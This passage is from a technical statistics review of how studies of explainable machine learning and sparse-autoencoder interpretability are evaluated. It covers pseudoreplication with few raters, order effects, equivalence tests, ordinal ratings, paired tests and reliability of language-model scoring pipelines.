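Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) list this error in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* and recommend a single test of the difference. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles that found the error in about half of those whose design allowed it. Its own survey found no improvement in neuroscience a decade later.

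When an abstract overstates a result, later papers can repeat the overstatement. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 study as attributing a statistically significant increase in accuracy to the explanations. Several people worked on both papers.

### Three analysts

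The chi-square test treats the 396 decisions as independent, but they came from three people. Differences in skill largely cancel out, because each analyst did about a third of the work in every condition.

The shared payments also matter little for the test. About 12.5% of the payments in each stage went to all three analysts so that Jesus and colleagues could measure agreement. The published agreement rates are consistent with ten shared payments, or 30 of the 200 decisions, in each of the first two stages. Even if the correctness of two analysts' decisions on the same payment had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be only 1.15, and p would rise from 0.028 to 0.04. Ten payments are far too few to measure agreement, though. In the study, Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, fell from 0.41 to −0.02 when the score appeared, and Jesus and colleagues suspect that the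 set was too small.

The serious problem is that the score may affect analysts differently. One may trust it too much, while another ignores it. Suppose the score has no effect on average across all fraud analysts, but its effect on individuals has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (an invented value). With three analysts and 200 payments per condition, the chi-square test would be significant at the 5% level about 20% of the time, and at the 10% level about 28% of the time. With 2,000 payments per condition, the rate at the 5% level would rise to about 61%, because the test would more reliably detect the score's effect on these three particular people.

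The natural test for a claim about analysts in general is a paired t-test on one difference per analyst. Three differences leave two degrees of freedom, so t must exceed 4.30 at the 5% level, compared with 1.96 in a very large sample. Jesus and colleagues don't publish each analyst's accuracy, so readers can't run this test. It would have had little power anyway, reaching significance only about 25% of the time even if the score had lowered every analyst's accuracy by exactly 11 points. Ten analysts sharing the same 200 payments per condition would have raised this to about 50%. McNemar's test, the usual choice for paired yes-or-no outcomes, can't be used because no payment appeared in two conditions.

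The small number of analysts is defensible. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who worked with the same retailer and analysts, note that these three were the only analysts available for this deployment. A company that only wants to know whether its current team benefits does not need to generalise to other analysts, so it can reasonably use decisions as the unit of analysis, provided that nothing else changed between the conditions.

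### Practice and the order of the stages

The analysts always saw the data-only payments first and the explanations last, so practice, fatigue or boredom could look like an effect of the score. Jesus and colleagues chose this order so that the analysts could get used to new information gradually. But with this order, no statistical test can separate the effect of the score from the effect of being in the second stage. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend presenting conclusions as tentative when a design can't separate an intervention from the passage of time.

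A later study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), measured practice effects in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts. The study randomised the conditions within each participant and included a term for repeated exposure in its statistical model. Median decision time fell by 21% with each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the case count, but accuracy showed no clear effect.

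If this is a natural logarithm of the number of cases a person has reviewed, their second 67 cases would take about 27% less time than their first 67. In the 2021 study, each analyst reviewed about 67 payments per stage, and decisions were 25% faster with the score than with data only. Practice alone could therefore produce a speed-up of that size. The three analysts already knew the system well, so they probably had less to learn than most of the 37 participants.

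The simplest remedy is to shuffle the conditions, so that an analyst sees one payment with an explanation and the next without. But people may then use what they learn from the explanations on the cases without them. *CoAX* (2026) deals with both problems in a study of 335 people who predicted an AI system's decisions. Each person saw only one type of explanation, so that learning from one type could not carry over to another, and did the test phases with and without explanations in random order.

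Researchers can also adjust for practice in the analysis. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 693 people made 7,455 decisions about whether a human or an AI had written a text. Each person received explanations from one method. The analysis uses a logistic mixed-effects model:

log-odds of a correct decision = β₀ + β_condition + β_AI · y + β_condition×AI · y + β_trial · trial number + u_participant + u_text

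Here y is 1 if an AI wrote the text and 0 if a human did. The trial number accounts for practice. The two u terms are random effects that account for differences in people's accuracy and in the texts' difficulty. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) also uses random effects for participants and items.

If y stood for fraud, this model would also account for the unequal shares of fraudulent payments in the 2021 study. Each analyst worked in every condition, so the model would need another term that lets the effect of the condition vary between analysts. But three analysts are too few to estimate that variation reliably. The trial number also can't separate practice from the effect of the score when every analyst goes through the stages in the same order.

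### The follow-up with placebo explanations

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes. They used 500 payments per condition and kept the real fraud rate of 15%. Analysts could also pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal work. The researchers counted these decisions as correct but added ten minutes to the decision time.

They also replaced accuracy as the main outcome with a measure of lost money, called percent dollar regret:

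regret = 1 − (realised revenue / possible revenue)

The formula weights each decision by the value of the payment. In the study, accepting a legitimate payment is worth four times its value, because the customer is likely to come back. Declining a legitimate payment loses 0.8 times its value, and accepting a fraudulent one loses three times its value. A missed fraud therefore costs 3.75 times as much as a wrongly declined payment of the same size. Accuracy counts both errors equally, and it is also a poor guide when fraud is rare. An analyst who accepted everything would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition.

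The other addition was two placebo conditions, because any extra box on the screen might slow people down or make them think harder, whatever it contains. One placebo showed features picked at random, and the other showed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an IP address. If real explanations help because of their content, they should help more than either placebo.

| Condition | Regret | Accuracy | Average time |
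|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 s |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s |

No explanation method differed significantly from the score alone in regret or accuracy, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations. The analysts could tell the difference, because they reported less confidence in their decisions with the placebos, but this had no visible effect on how well they decided.

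The analysts made decisions significantly more slowly with TreeSHAP (the version of SHAP for tree-based models) or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. Practice can't explain this slowdown, because the explanations came last and practice should have made the analysts faster. The speed-up from data only to the score is less convincing, because practice could have contributed to it.

The fixed order also weakens the comparison with the placebos. Of the explanation conditions, TreeSHAP came first and the placebos last. The analysts were slower with TreeSHAP than with random features (p = 0.08). Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time the placebos appeared. Mixing the placebos randomly among the real explanations would have avoided this ambiguity.

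The analysts were less accurate with the score in the 2021 study but more accurate with it in the follow-up (p = 0.03). Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to design choices such as the fraud rate. The different mix of payments can't explain the reversal by itself. If 15% of the payments in the 2021 study had been fraudulent and the analysts had made errors at the same rates, their accuracy would still have been lower with the score (72%) than with data only (77%). The analysts may have behaved differently in the follow-up because fraud was rarer or because they had a third option, or one of the two results may be largely chance.

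To check that the results did not depend on one unusual analyst, Amarasinghe and colleagues also fitted regression models that control for the analyst, and their findings held. These models adjust for differences in analysts' average speed or skill but not for differences in how they respond to explanations, so the follow-up has the same limit as the first study in generalizing to other analysts.

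### No significant difference is not equality

The abstract of the follow-up accurately says that there was no evidence that the explanations added anything, but a later heading makes the stronger claim that explanations do not provide incremental benefit for this task. A non-significant result can't support that claim by itself, because the study may have been too small to detect a benefit. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found that 108 articles in one psychology journal had used the words "no effect", almost all of them on the basis of a non-significant test.

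An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, ideally before seeing the data. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as Δ in one direction or the other. For an observed difference d with standard error SE, the researcher runs two one-sided tests:

t_L = (d + Δ)/SE and t_U = (d − Δ)/SE

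In a large sample, we can conclude at the 5% level that the conditions are practically equivalent only if t_L is above about 1.64 and t_U is below about −1.64. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −Δ and Δ.

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) give figures for a rough version of this test in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*. They recalculated the analysts' regret as 9.2% with the score (90% interval 6.8 to 11.2) and 9.7% with TreeSHAP (7.8 to 11.6). The difference is 0.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.77 if the two estimates are independent. For a margin of 2 points, t_L is 1.41 and t_U is −0.85, so neither test is significant. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2.4 to 3.4 points, so TreeSHAP could have cut the analysts' regret by about a quarter or raised it by more than a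 third.

The data do make a benefit of more than about 2.4 points unlikely for these analysts, which is useful to a company that would only pay for explanations with a larger benefit. Lakens notes that researchers who care about only one direction can run just one of the two tests. Isager and Fitzgerald explain how to run three-sided testing, an extension that also checks whether the effect is reliably larger than the margin.

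Establishing equivalence usually takes a lot of data. If TreeSHAP made no difference, showing equivalence within a margin of 2 points with 80% power would take about 3,300 payments per condition instead of 500. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to these three analysts.

Two non-significant results together are not evidence of equality either. Martin and colleagues trained machine-learning models to detect fraud from the same information the analysts had seen. They found no significant difference between the explanation methods and the score alone, and concluded that their simulation matched the human study. But their intervals were also wide, with regret between 5.2% and 10.5% for TreeSHAP and between 4.7% and 12.7% for the score. They acknowledge that their statistical power was limited.

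More participants reduce the problem but don't remove it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that none of their eight explanation variants improved accuracy. With the best variant, the estimated odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. The published standard error gives a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a substantial gain is still possible.

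## Human ratings of sparse autoencoder features: ordinal labels in matched pairs

People who rate the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually choose from a few ordered labels, such as No, Maybe and Yes, with no known spacing between them. The ratings are also grouped, because each rater labels many features. An early comparison of two kinds of SAE shows how much uncertainty can remain even when the analysis handles this grouping carefully.

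### The gated SAE study

A standard SAE uses one calculation to determine both whether a feature is active and how strongly. Its training penalises strong activations, so it systematically underestimates them. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) used separate calculations for the two and applied the penalty only to the first. Their gated SAEs reconstructed a model's activations more accurately with the same number of active features. The team then asked whether the features were also easier to interpret.

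The features came from SAEs trained at several layers of two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Each layer had three sites: the attention output, the output of the MLP (a small network that processes each position in the text separately), and the residual stream, which carries the running total of the layers' outputs. For Pythia, five raters each judged one gated and one baseline feature for every combination of site and layer, 150 features in total. For Gemma, seven raters judged 192 features in total. Every rater was either an author of the paper or an experienced colleague.

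Raters saw the features in random order without knowing which kind of SAE they came from. They looked for an explanation of the texts that activated each feature most strongly, then labelled the feature interpretable (Yes), uninterpretable (No) or Maybe. The analysis counted No as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues paired each gated label with a baseline label from the same rater, model, layer and site, giving 171 pairs. The two labels in a pair describe different features, but pairing still removes most of the effect of a strict rater or a difficult layer. The mean difference was 0.13 in favour of the gated SAEs, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative ones, gave p = 0.060.

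A gain of 0.13 is equivalent to 13% of features moving up by one label. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gated features are at least comparable to baseline features, but can't say definitively that the gated ones are better. This is a fair reading. The interval makes a clear disadvantage unlikely, but it includes gains of up to 0.26, so the data support "not worse" better than the abstract's "similarly interpretable".

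### Sites, layers and raters

To see whether the result varied, they used the Friedman test, a rank-based relative of ANOVA for matched data. It ranks the k conditions within each of n blocks, such as raters, and adds up the ranks Rⱼ for each condition j:

χ²_F = 12/(nk(k + 1)) × Σⱼ Rⱼ² − 3n(k + 1), with k − 1 degrees of freedom

With only three labels, many ranks are tied, and software corrects the formula for this. If the conditions have a natural order, such as layers from early to late, Page's test is more sensitive to a steady trend. It multiplies each condition's rank total Rⱼ by the condition's position j in that order and adds the results to get L = Σⱼ j·Rⱼ.

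Each test was run on the raw labels and on the differences between gated and baseline labels:

| Comparison | p, raw labels | p, gated minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sites (Friedman) | 0.92 | 0.047 |
| Pythia layers (Page) | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Pythia layers (Friedman) | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Gemma layers (Page) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gemma layers (Friedman) | 0.003 | 0.64 |
| Pythia raters (Friedman) | 0.13 | 0.05 |
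| Gemma raters (Friedman) | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Raters across both models (Kruskal-Wallis, for unmatched groups) | 0.01 | 0.71 |

The two p-values for sites are compatible because they come from tests of different effects. The test on the raw labels is about whether features from some sites are easier to interpret overall, and the test on the differences is about whether the advantage of gated SAEs depends on the site. Suppose baseline and gated features average 1.0 and 1.4 at one site, and 1.2 and 1.2 at another. The overall average is 1.2 at both sites, but gated SAEs have an advantage only at the first.

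In the study, the mean gain was 0.40 for MLP outputs (p = 0.003), 0.05 for attention outputs and −0.07 for the residual stream, so nearly all of the overall gain came from MLP outputs. That result is still significant after a Bonferroni correction for three sites (p = 0.009), but not after one for all 24 tests in the human study (p ≈ 0.07). The advantage at MLP outputs is a good hypothesis to test in a new study, but it hasn't been established yet.

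Six of the 16 p-values in the table are 0.05 or lower, where chance alone would produce about one, so some of the variation is probably real. The differences between raters across both models are harder to interpret, because some raters saw more Pythia features and others more Gemma features. Rater and model are therefore partly mixed up in that comparison. (Every rater saw equal numbers of gated and baseline features, so this does not bias the main result.)

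### What equal spacing assumes

Coding No, Maybe and Yes as 0, 1 and 2 assumes that Maybe lies halfway between No and Yes. A t-test or ANOVA on these numbers compares averages, so its conclusion can depend on that assumption. Suppose every feature of method A gets a Maybe, while method B gets 45% Yes and 55% No. Method A has the higher average, 1.0 compared with 0.9. But if a Maybe is worth only 0.5, because a vague explanation is of little use, method A's average falls to 0.5 and method B's is higher.

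*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), which discusses ratings of computer-generated text, points out that nobody can verify whether a rater perceives the steps between labels as equal, and that averaging can reverse the true preference between two systems. However, if a method gets more Yes labels and fewer No labels than its rival, its average is higher whatever value between 0 and 2 a Maybe has. Publishing the share of each label lets readers check this.

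Some rank-based tests also assume that the labels are equally spaced. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, note that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test subtracts the paired labels before ranking the differences. In the gated SAE study, it therefore treats a change from No to Maybe as equal to a change from Maybe to Yes. This assumption is mild with three labels, because a change from No to Yes is larger than either however the labels are spaced. A sign test avoids the assumption by counting only how many differences are positive and how many are negative, but it has somewhat less power.

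### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression uses the order of the labels without fixing the distances between them. It assumes that each feature has an unobserved, continuous level of interpretability, and that raters switch from one label to the next when this level crosses a threshold. If the level is normally distributed, the probability of label k or lower is

P(Y ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − βx)

where x is 1 for gated features and 0 for baseline ones, τₖ is the threshold above label k, and β is the gain in standard deviations. The model estimates β and the thresholds together from the data.

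Suppose baseline features get 31% No, 38% Maybe and 31% Yes, which puts the thresholds at about −0.5 and 0.5. A gain of β = 0.5 changes the shares to 16%, 34% and 50%, and the average label rises from 1.00 to 1.34. At a site where baseline features already get 84% Yes, the same gain raises the average only from 1.82 to 1.93, because most labels are already at the maximum. A researcher using ANOVA could conclude that the method helps more at the first site, although the underlying gain is identical. This ceiling effect probably does not explain the differences between sites in the gated SAE study, since there was no sign that raw labels were higher at some sites than others.

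Unequal spread can also produce a significant difference between two methods with the same average interpretability. For example, if both averages are one standard deviation above the middle of the Maybe range, but the second method's features vary twice as much, the average labels are 1.62 and 1.37, and a t-test with enough features will find a significant difference. This is a false positive if the claim is about underlying interpretability, but not if it is about the labels, whose averages do differ. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, warn that treating the labels as plain numbers leaves no sure way to detect such problems.

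The basic ordinal model would also give misleading results here because it assumes equal spread. An extended version estimates the spread separately for each condition. But with three labels and two conditions, this version has four parameters for four independent proportions, so it fits any data perfectly and the fit can't be used to check whether the model is right. That check is possible on a scale with five or more labels.

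The choice between ANOVA and ordinal regression can change a study's results. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a virtual-reality study in which ANOVAs had found no differences in workload between four ways of learning a task. Ordinal regression found two differences, with p = 0.019 and p = 0.037. This is weak evidence that the ANOVAs missed real effects. The reanalysis made three comparisons for each of nine workload questions, and 27 tests would produce more than one false positive on average.

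Simulations provide stronger evidence for ordinal models. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) simulated rating studies of generated text and found that an ordinal model with 50 texts had about as much power as a linear model with 100. But they generated the data from an ordinal model, which favours that model. The two analyses also calculated p-values differently, so part of the gap could come from a difference in false positive rates. Ordinal regression is still a sensible default for short scales, but with real ratings it probably adds less power than doubling the sample size would.

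### Why an ordinary chi-square test fails on pairs

Researchers who dislike averaging labels may count them instead and run a chi-square test. With paired labels this is a mistake. Suppose raters label 100 matched pairs of features Yes or No:

| | Baseline Yes | Baseline No |
|---|---|---|
| **Gated Yes** | 60 | 18 |
| **Gated No** | 8 | 14 |

Gated features get 78 Yes labels out of 100, and baseline features get 68 out of 100. An ordinary chi-square test treats the 200 labels as independent and gives χ² = 2.54 and p = 0.11.

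McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose labels differ. The 60 pairs with two Yes labels and the 14 with none say nothing about which kind of SAE is better. If neither is better, each of the other 26 pairs is equally likely to favour either one. With b = 18 and c = 8,

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 10²/26 = 3.85, with 1 degree of freedom

and p is about 0.05. The estimated gain is 10 percentage points in both tests, but pairing lowers its standard error from 6.3 to 5.1 points. Here, ignoring the structure of the data hides a difference instead of exaggerating one. The evidence is still borderline, since an exact version of McNemar's test, based on the binomial distribution, gives p = 0.08.

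A worse mistake is to run the chi-square test on the table of pairs. This gives χ² = 13.0 and p = 0.0003, but it only shows that the two labels in a pair agree more often than chance. Swapping the 18 and the 8 would give the same χ² and p, even though the baseline features would then be better.

Most tests for independent groups have a counterpart for matched data:

| Data | Independent groups | Matched data |
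|---|---|---|
| Yes or No, two conditions | Chi-square | McNemar |
| Yes or No, several conditions | Chi-square | Cochran's Q |
| Ordered labels, two conditions | Mann-Whitney | Sign test or Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| Ordered labels, several conditions | Kruskal-Wallis | Friedman, or Page for a trend |

The matched tests, like the paired t-test, need independent pairs or blocks, but in the gated SAE study at most 12 people produced all 171 pairs.

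### Raters and features are both samples

A claim that gated features are easier to interpret is about features that nobody rated and people who took no part in the study. Both the features and the raters are samples from larger populations, and each adds its own uncertainty. Suppose R raters all judge the same I gated features and the same I baseline features. The variance of the estimated gain is then

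Var(gain) = σ_p²/R + 2σ_f²/I + 2σ_e²/(RI)

Here σ_p is the standard deviation of raters' preferences for one kind of SAE over the other, σ_f is the standard deviation of interpretability across features, and σ_e is the standard deviation of the remaining noise. Adding features shrinks the last two terms but not σ_p²/R, and adding raters does not shrink 2σ_f²/I.

A common shortcut is to average each feature's ratings and run a t-test across features. This leaves out σ_p²/R, so the conclusion applies to other features but only to the same raters. Averaging over features and testing across raters has the opposite limitation. Howcroft and Rieser recommend a mixed-effects model with random effects for both raters and items, which also lets the preference for one system over another vary by rater.

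In the gated SAE study, the interval implies a standard error of about 0.08. If raters' preferences varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented value), the standard error for a claim about raters in general would be about 0.10, and the one-sided p-value would rise from 0.06 to about 0.1. The study provides little information about the true standard deviation. Its p-values for differences in preference between raters were 0.05 for Pythia and 0.76 for Gemma. No two people rated the same feature, so the data also can't show how often raters would agree about one.

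### A language model as the rater

RouteSAE, a later design, collects features from several layers of a model by choosing one layer's activations for each input. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rated 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE on a scale from 1 to 5. RouteSAE averaged above 4.4 at every sparsity level. The average for TopK, a standard SAE that keeps a fixed number of features active, fell from just over 4.0 with 48 active features to about 3.7 with 72.

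The abstract reports a 22.3% higher interpretability score, but percentages have no clear meaning on this scale because they depend on how the labels are numbered. A rise from 3.68 to 4.50, for example, is 22.3%, but it would be 31% if the same five labels ran from 0 to 4. The steps between labels are also unequal. A 5 means a clear pattern without exceptions and a 4 allows one or two exceptions, while a 3 means a clear overall pattern and a 2 means a broad theme that lacks structure.

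Shi and colleagues report no test or interval. They call the scores indicative rather than definitive because both the choice of features and GPT-4o's scoring are partly random. The choice of features is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can be at most 1.43 for scores that average 4.4 and 1.87 for scores that average 3.7. Even if both standard deviations were that large, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.24, so a gap of 0.7 would be about three standard errors.

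This applies only to features that exceeded a fixed activation threshold in at least four contexts, which a little over 4,000 of RouteSAE's 16,384 features did. Higher thresholds led to higher scores, and the same threshold may be stricter for one SAE than for another, so the two samples may come from differently selected populations.

The bigger gap in the evidence is that GPT-4o was the only rater. With R = 1, the term σ_p²/R stays at its full size however many features GPT-4o rates. Being equally strict with every SAE would not bias the comparison, but a preference for the kind of feature that RouteSAE finds would be indistinguishable from better interpretability in its ratings.

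Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, make the same point about language models that judge chatbots. More comparisons narrow the interval around a biased estimate without correcting it. They propose a many-facet Rasch model, a form of ordinal regression in which

P(score = k) ∝ exp Σₘ₌₁ᵏ (θ − δ − α − τₘ)

θ is the quality of the system, δ the difficulty of the item, α the severity of the judge, and the thresholds τₘ need not be equally spaced. (For the lowest score, k = 0, the sum is zero.) Their pairwise model adds a term for a judge's affinity for particular systems. But with one judge and no outside standard, no model can separate an affinity for RouteSAE's features from their quality.

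Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 100 RouteSAE features. GPT-4o and the annotators put nearly identical shares of features in each category, and most of their scores differed by less than 2 points. On a five-point scale, scores for a single feature could still differ by one point, which is more than the gap between the SAEs. Such errors would average out if they went in both directions equally often for every SAE, but the comparison included no features from the other SAEs. Blind human ratings of RouteSAE and TopK features would show whether GPT-4o's scores favor one of them.

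## Scores produced by language models: analysis of variance and effect sizes

Researchers who use a language model as the rater can score thousands of features, which gives their average scores narrow confidence intervals. These intervals usually reflect only the choice of features, not differences between training runs or between versions of the scoring pipeline. Those differences can be larger than the gain a paper reports.

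### How the pipeline works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline with three steps:

1. The researchers run a large body of text through the model and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. A language model called the explainer sees texts that activate the feature, with the active tokens highlighted, and writes a short description. In this study it saw 40 texts of 32 tokens each.
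3. Another language model, the scorer, reads the description and uses it to predict the feature's activity on further texts.

The scorer's task depends on the metric. In simulation, the score is the correlation r between predicted and real activations, pooled over all tokens from all texts. This mixes two abilities, finding the right texts and finding the right tokens within them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, separates the two:

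r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within texts and r_b is the correlation between the texts' averages. The share of variance that lies between texts is η² for the real activations and η̂² for the predictions. Predicting each text's average activation for every token in it would give a score of exactly η. This score would average 0.288 over 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Predictions can therefore get a respectable simulation score without distinguishing between tokens in the same text.

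In detection, the scorer only decides which texts activate the feature. Some papers, such as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), report the share of correct answers, and others report the area under the ROC curve. The two are equal when the answers are yes or no and texts that do and don't activate the feature are equally common. Fuzzing is similar, but the scorer decides whether marked tokens in each text fit the description. Guessing gives about 0.5 on both tasks.

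Purity reverses the question and asks whether strong activations occur only with the described concept. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, have a language model rate how clearly each text expresses the concept (0, 1 or 2), drop the ambiguous 1s and rank the remaining texts by activation. The score is the average precision:

AP = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the top j texts that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept texts found among those j. If the concept appears in the first and third of four texts, AP is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 0.83. Guessing gives roughly the share of concept texts in the sample, so purity scores from differently composed samples are not comparable.

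The metrics can rank features differently. In the sample Puri and colleagues used, the 10% of features with the best simulation scores had lower average purity than the full sample.

A scorer can get a high score without using the description. Neuronpedia crops most of its stored texts so that the strongest activation falls on the centre token. Chen tested a rule that classifies a text as active whenever its centre token is marked. Over 500 features, the rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive texts) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. When the marks in inactive texts were placed at random, the rule's balanced accuracy was only 0.880. But a rule that counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, reached 0.969.

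The language models may not have used these shortcuts. In the few cases where the centre rule gave the wrong answer, they rarely made the same mistake. A good control is to shuffle the descriptions between features. On texts cut at random positions, one commercial scorer's simulation score was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. (A network with random weights is another useful baseline.)

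### One hundred neurons from one network

*Sparse Transformer* compares a sparse and a dense network in a way that is typical of current practice. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from each network, then classified 20 new texts per neuron, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The average score was 0.866 for the sparse network (95% interval 0.82 to 0.91) and 0.605 for the dense network (95% interval 0.55 to 0.65).

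The intervals imply a standard error of about 0.034 for the difference of 0.261, so chance in the choice of neurons can't explain the difference. However, the researchers trained only one network per configuration, and all 35 networks share a random seed and data order. They used three seeds only in a separate comparison of SAEs with a related method. The intervals over neurons therefore support a claim about the neurons of these two networks, but not about those of retrained networks.

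The broader claim, that sparse training produces more interpretable neurons, is probably still right. If average scores varied between trainings with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two networks would have a standard deviation of √2 σ. For a gap of 0.261 to fall within the usual 95% range of chance variation, σ would have to be at least 0.094. The study's three dense networks, which differ in width, scored 0.565, 0.605 and 0.667. Their standard deviation is only 0.051, and some of that may be a real effect of width. This evidence is indirect, since a shared data order could hide some of the variation. Chance differences between trainings could much more easily explain a gap of 0.03, even if thousands of neurons made it highly significant.

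### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores depend on the pipeline. They used SAEs trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. Each experiment changed one thing:

- **Corpus:** four collections of text (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code).
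- **Draw:** five random samples of 10 texts from the 100 that activate a feature most.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original description and three rewordings.
- **Architecture:** three types of SAE (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Standard), with one SAE of each type per language model.

Gemini Flash was the scorer in every experiment. The first four experiments used the same BatchTopK SAE features under every condition. This was impossible when comparing architectures, because different SAEs learn different features.

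### How reliable is one feature's score?

Van der Ben and colleagues use the intraclass correlation (ICC) as a measure of reliability. Each feature is now a group, and its scores under different conditions are the members. A high ICC is good news here, because it means that a feature's score stays much the same when the pipeline changes. With k scores per feature, the simplest version is

ICC = (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (k − 1) MS_within)

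In a one-way ANOVA that treats the features as conditions, F is MS_between divided by MS_within. With 250 features, five draws per feature and F = 2, the p-value is far below 0.001, which is strong evidence that the features differ. But the ICC is only 1/6, so a single score is a poor guide to which features are better.

The table gives the ICCs for Pythia first and Apertus second. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor.

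| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description mostly made little difference, but changing the example texts made a great deal. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions about algebraic equations, yet the simulation scores ran from −0.18 to 0.73. (A share of variance can't be negative, but its estimate can be, when scores of the same feature differ more than scores of different features.)

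This matters most to researchers who pick out individual features. The ten Pythia features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Averaging over draws makes scores more reliable. If one score has reliability ρ, the mean of k scores has reliability kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). For detection on Pythia, five draws would raise reliability from 0.18 to about 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws.

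A low ICC can have causes other than noise. A feature that responds to program code should score differently on GitHub and Wikipedia, although van der Ben and colleagues note that scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. An ICC is also low when features hardly differ from one another. Mean fuzzing scores on Pythia were between 0.53 and 0.57, barely better than guessing, while the language models in Chen's data averaged 0.838 on another SAE. The conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable may therefore apply only to this version of it.

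Mean simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia. If each feature had its own random sample of texts, the mean over 239 features should vary by only about 0.02. On Apertus the five means followed almost the same pattern, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Each draw must have had something in common across all features and both models. One possible cause is a shared random seed that picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 texts. In that case the experiment has five random samples in total, not five per feature, which is another case of pseudoreplication.

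Removing these shared shifts raises the ICC for simulation on Pythia from −0.02 to only about 0.12, so individual scores remain unreliable. The published simulation prompt also elicits one number per text instead of one per token, which limits comparisons with simulation scores from other papers.

### Fixed and random effects

To compare the sources of variation, van der Ben and colleagues use a random-effects model:

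score = μ + feature + corpus + draw + explainer + architecture

Each term after μ is a random deviation with its own variance, called a variance component. (The published equation has no term for paraphrases, although the results include them.)

An effect is fixed if the researcher cares about the particular conditions in the study, and the analysis estimates a mean for each. It is random if the conditions are a sample from a larger population, and the analysis estimates how much that population varies. Draws are clearly random effects, because researchers don't care whether draw 3 is better than draw 4. Architectures are usually fixed, because a paper that proposes a new SAE makes a claim about that SAE rather than architectures in general.

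The usual ANOVA asks only whether the condition means differ. With n independent scores per condition, the expected value of MS_between is

σ²_within + n σ²_condition

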